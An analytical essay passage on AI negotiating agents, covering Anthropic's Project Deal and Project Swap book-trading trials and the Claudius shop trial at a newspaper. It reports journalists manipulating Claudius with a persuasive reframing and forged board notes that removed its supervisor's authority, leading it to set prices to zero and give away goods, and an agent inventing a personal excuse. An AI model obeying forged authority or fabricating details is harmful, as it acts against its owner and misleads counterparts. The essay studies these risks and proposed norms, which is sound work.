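Project Deal does not contradict the large effects that hostile and greedy prompts had in some of the simulated games. A request to bargain hard mostly changes an agent's tone and opening offers. The friendly and aggressive agents were all buying and selling for their owners, within limits the owners had set. In the terms of the harbour game, most of them probably gave their owner's payoff a similar weight. The agent whose owner wanted to help colleagues with their hobbies is an exception, because that request changes the agent's goal as well as its manner.

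The market also gave an aggressive agent little power, because the other agents on Slack could ignore one that demanded too much and trade with someone else. In the earlier cases, SportCo controlled the final offer and the newcomer at the lake needed nobody's consent. The goods on Slack were cheap, the owners were colleagues, and Anthropic does not report any instructions to deceive, threaten or sabotage anyone.

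It is also uncertain how aggressively the agents behaved. Anthropic points out that Claude could follow instructions about style very closely. One owner, Rowan, asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept up the act through its listings and offers. But playing a character doesn't show that a model will hold out for a better price when told to, and this agent split the difference when it bought a bike for \$65.

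Anthropic notes some tension between its result and the work of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. The prompt competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* also linked dominant prompts to larger shares. It included over 180,000 negotiations, enough to detect effects that could not be detected with 69 owners.

### A second trial with books

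Anthropic removed the main weakness of Project Deal in its later *Project Swap* (2026) by assigning the agents' instructions itself. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, gives the number of participants as 201. Half the agents were told to be ruthless. The other half were told to make sure that everyone got a book they liked, so the instructions changed the agents' goals as well as their tone.

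The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Realtid, moving from Haiku to Opus improved the result by about 0.12, six times as much. This is better support for Anthropic's view that the model matters more, especially because the company re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Realtid gives no interval for either figure and doesn't say whether they come from the live trades or the re-runs.

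Agents may have gained little from ruthlessness because they did not know their owners' tastes well. Each owner also ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, when an agent swaps a book for one it ranks higher, the owner will prefer the old book about 39% of the time, and bargaining harder doesn't help in those cases. A stronger model might gain partly by understanding its owner better, so some of the 0.12 might reflect comprehension instead of negotiating skill. Anthropic likewise attributes most of the market's shortfall to missing information about the owners and thinks the agents traded well.

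NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everybody would get one. An owner who wants to be generous to colleagues may be happy with that, but an owner who expected the agent to get the best available book has reason to complain.

### Customers who try to break the shop

Most of the pressure in these two markets came from other agents acting for colleagues. Human customers put an agent under much more pressure in a separate trial at *The Wall Street Journal*.

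The trial grew out of a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, manage the stock and set the prices. Anthropic then moved the experiment to the newspaper's offices, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to Claudius on Slack.

They twice talked Claudius into cutting every price to zero, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they presented forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of Claudius's supervisor, another AI agent. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away. It finished more than \$1,000 in the red.

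In the first trick, the journalists used persuasion, offering Claudius a new way of seeing its role. The second relied on deception, resembling the false claims of authority that the profit-driven attackers discovered in simulated bargaining. A supervising agent offered little protection once a forged document could remove it from the chain of command. A mandate with a minimum price would have prevented the giveaways in both cases.

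The trial is good evidence that determined people could make such an agent act against its owner, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary shop. The journalists could watch one another's attempts in a shared channel and try again after each failure, and they would get a better story if the shop failed. The trial also had no comparison shop with ordinary customers. Claudius had already behaved strangely in Anthropic's office. PYMNTS reports that it ordered tungsten cubes there and promised to appear in person wearing a blazer and a red tie. The journalists may therefore not have caused all of its mistakes.

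### What an agent owes the other side

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how an agent should negotiate for its user while keeping the outcome fair. According to Realtid, the report relies on people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. Possible uses range from haggling over a purchase to negotiating a salary. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is looking for rules it calls "negotiating norms", which would apply when one user's interests conflict with another's.

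Lawyers are a useful comparison because they may take their client's side, but only within limits. In the United States, a lawyer may bargain hard but may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. A similar rule for agents would permit instructions to be greedy but forbid instructions to deceive.

Agents can break such a rule without any instruction to lie. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog claimed it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The false claim did no harm, but an agent that makes up details about itself might also make up details about a bike's condition.

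Realtid reports that Project Swap's researchers also look to rules for human representatives, such as the requirement that American stockbrokers seek the best available price for their clients, and licensing exams for brokers and advisers. They suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These measures mainly protect the agent's own client and would not settle how much a ruthless agent may take from a cooperative one.

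Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". A single question before the purchase would have kept one Project Deal owner from ending up with the same snowboard he already had. But an agent that asked before every offer would save its owner little time, and one that suspected every counterpart would turn down honest deals.

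Users could also sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. If the newsroom shop had accepted changes of authority only with a valid signature, the forged board notes would have failed. The appeal to communist roots might still have worked, because it changed how Claudius used authority it already had. A signature also wouldn't stop an owner from giving the agent hostile instructions. If the document included the owner's lowest acceptable price, the agent would have to hide that part from the other side.
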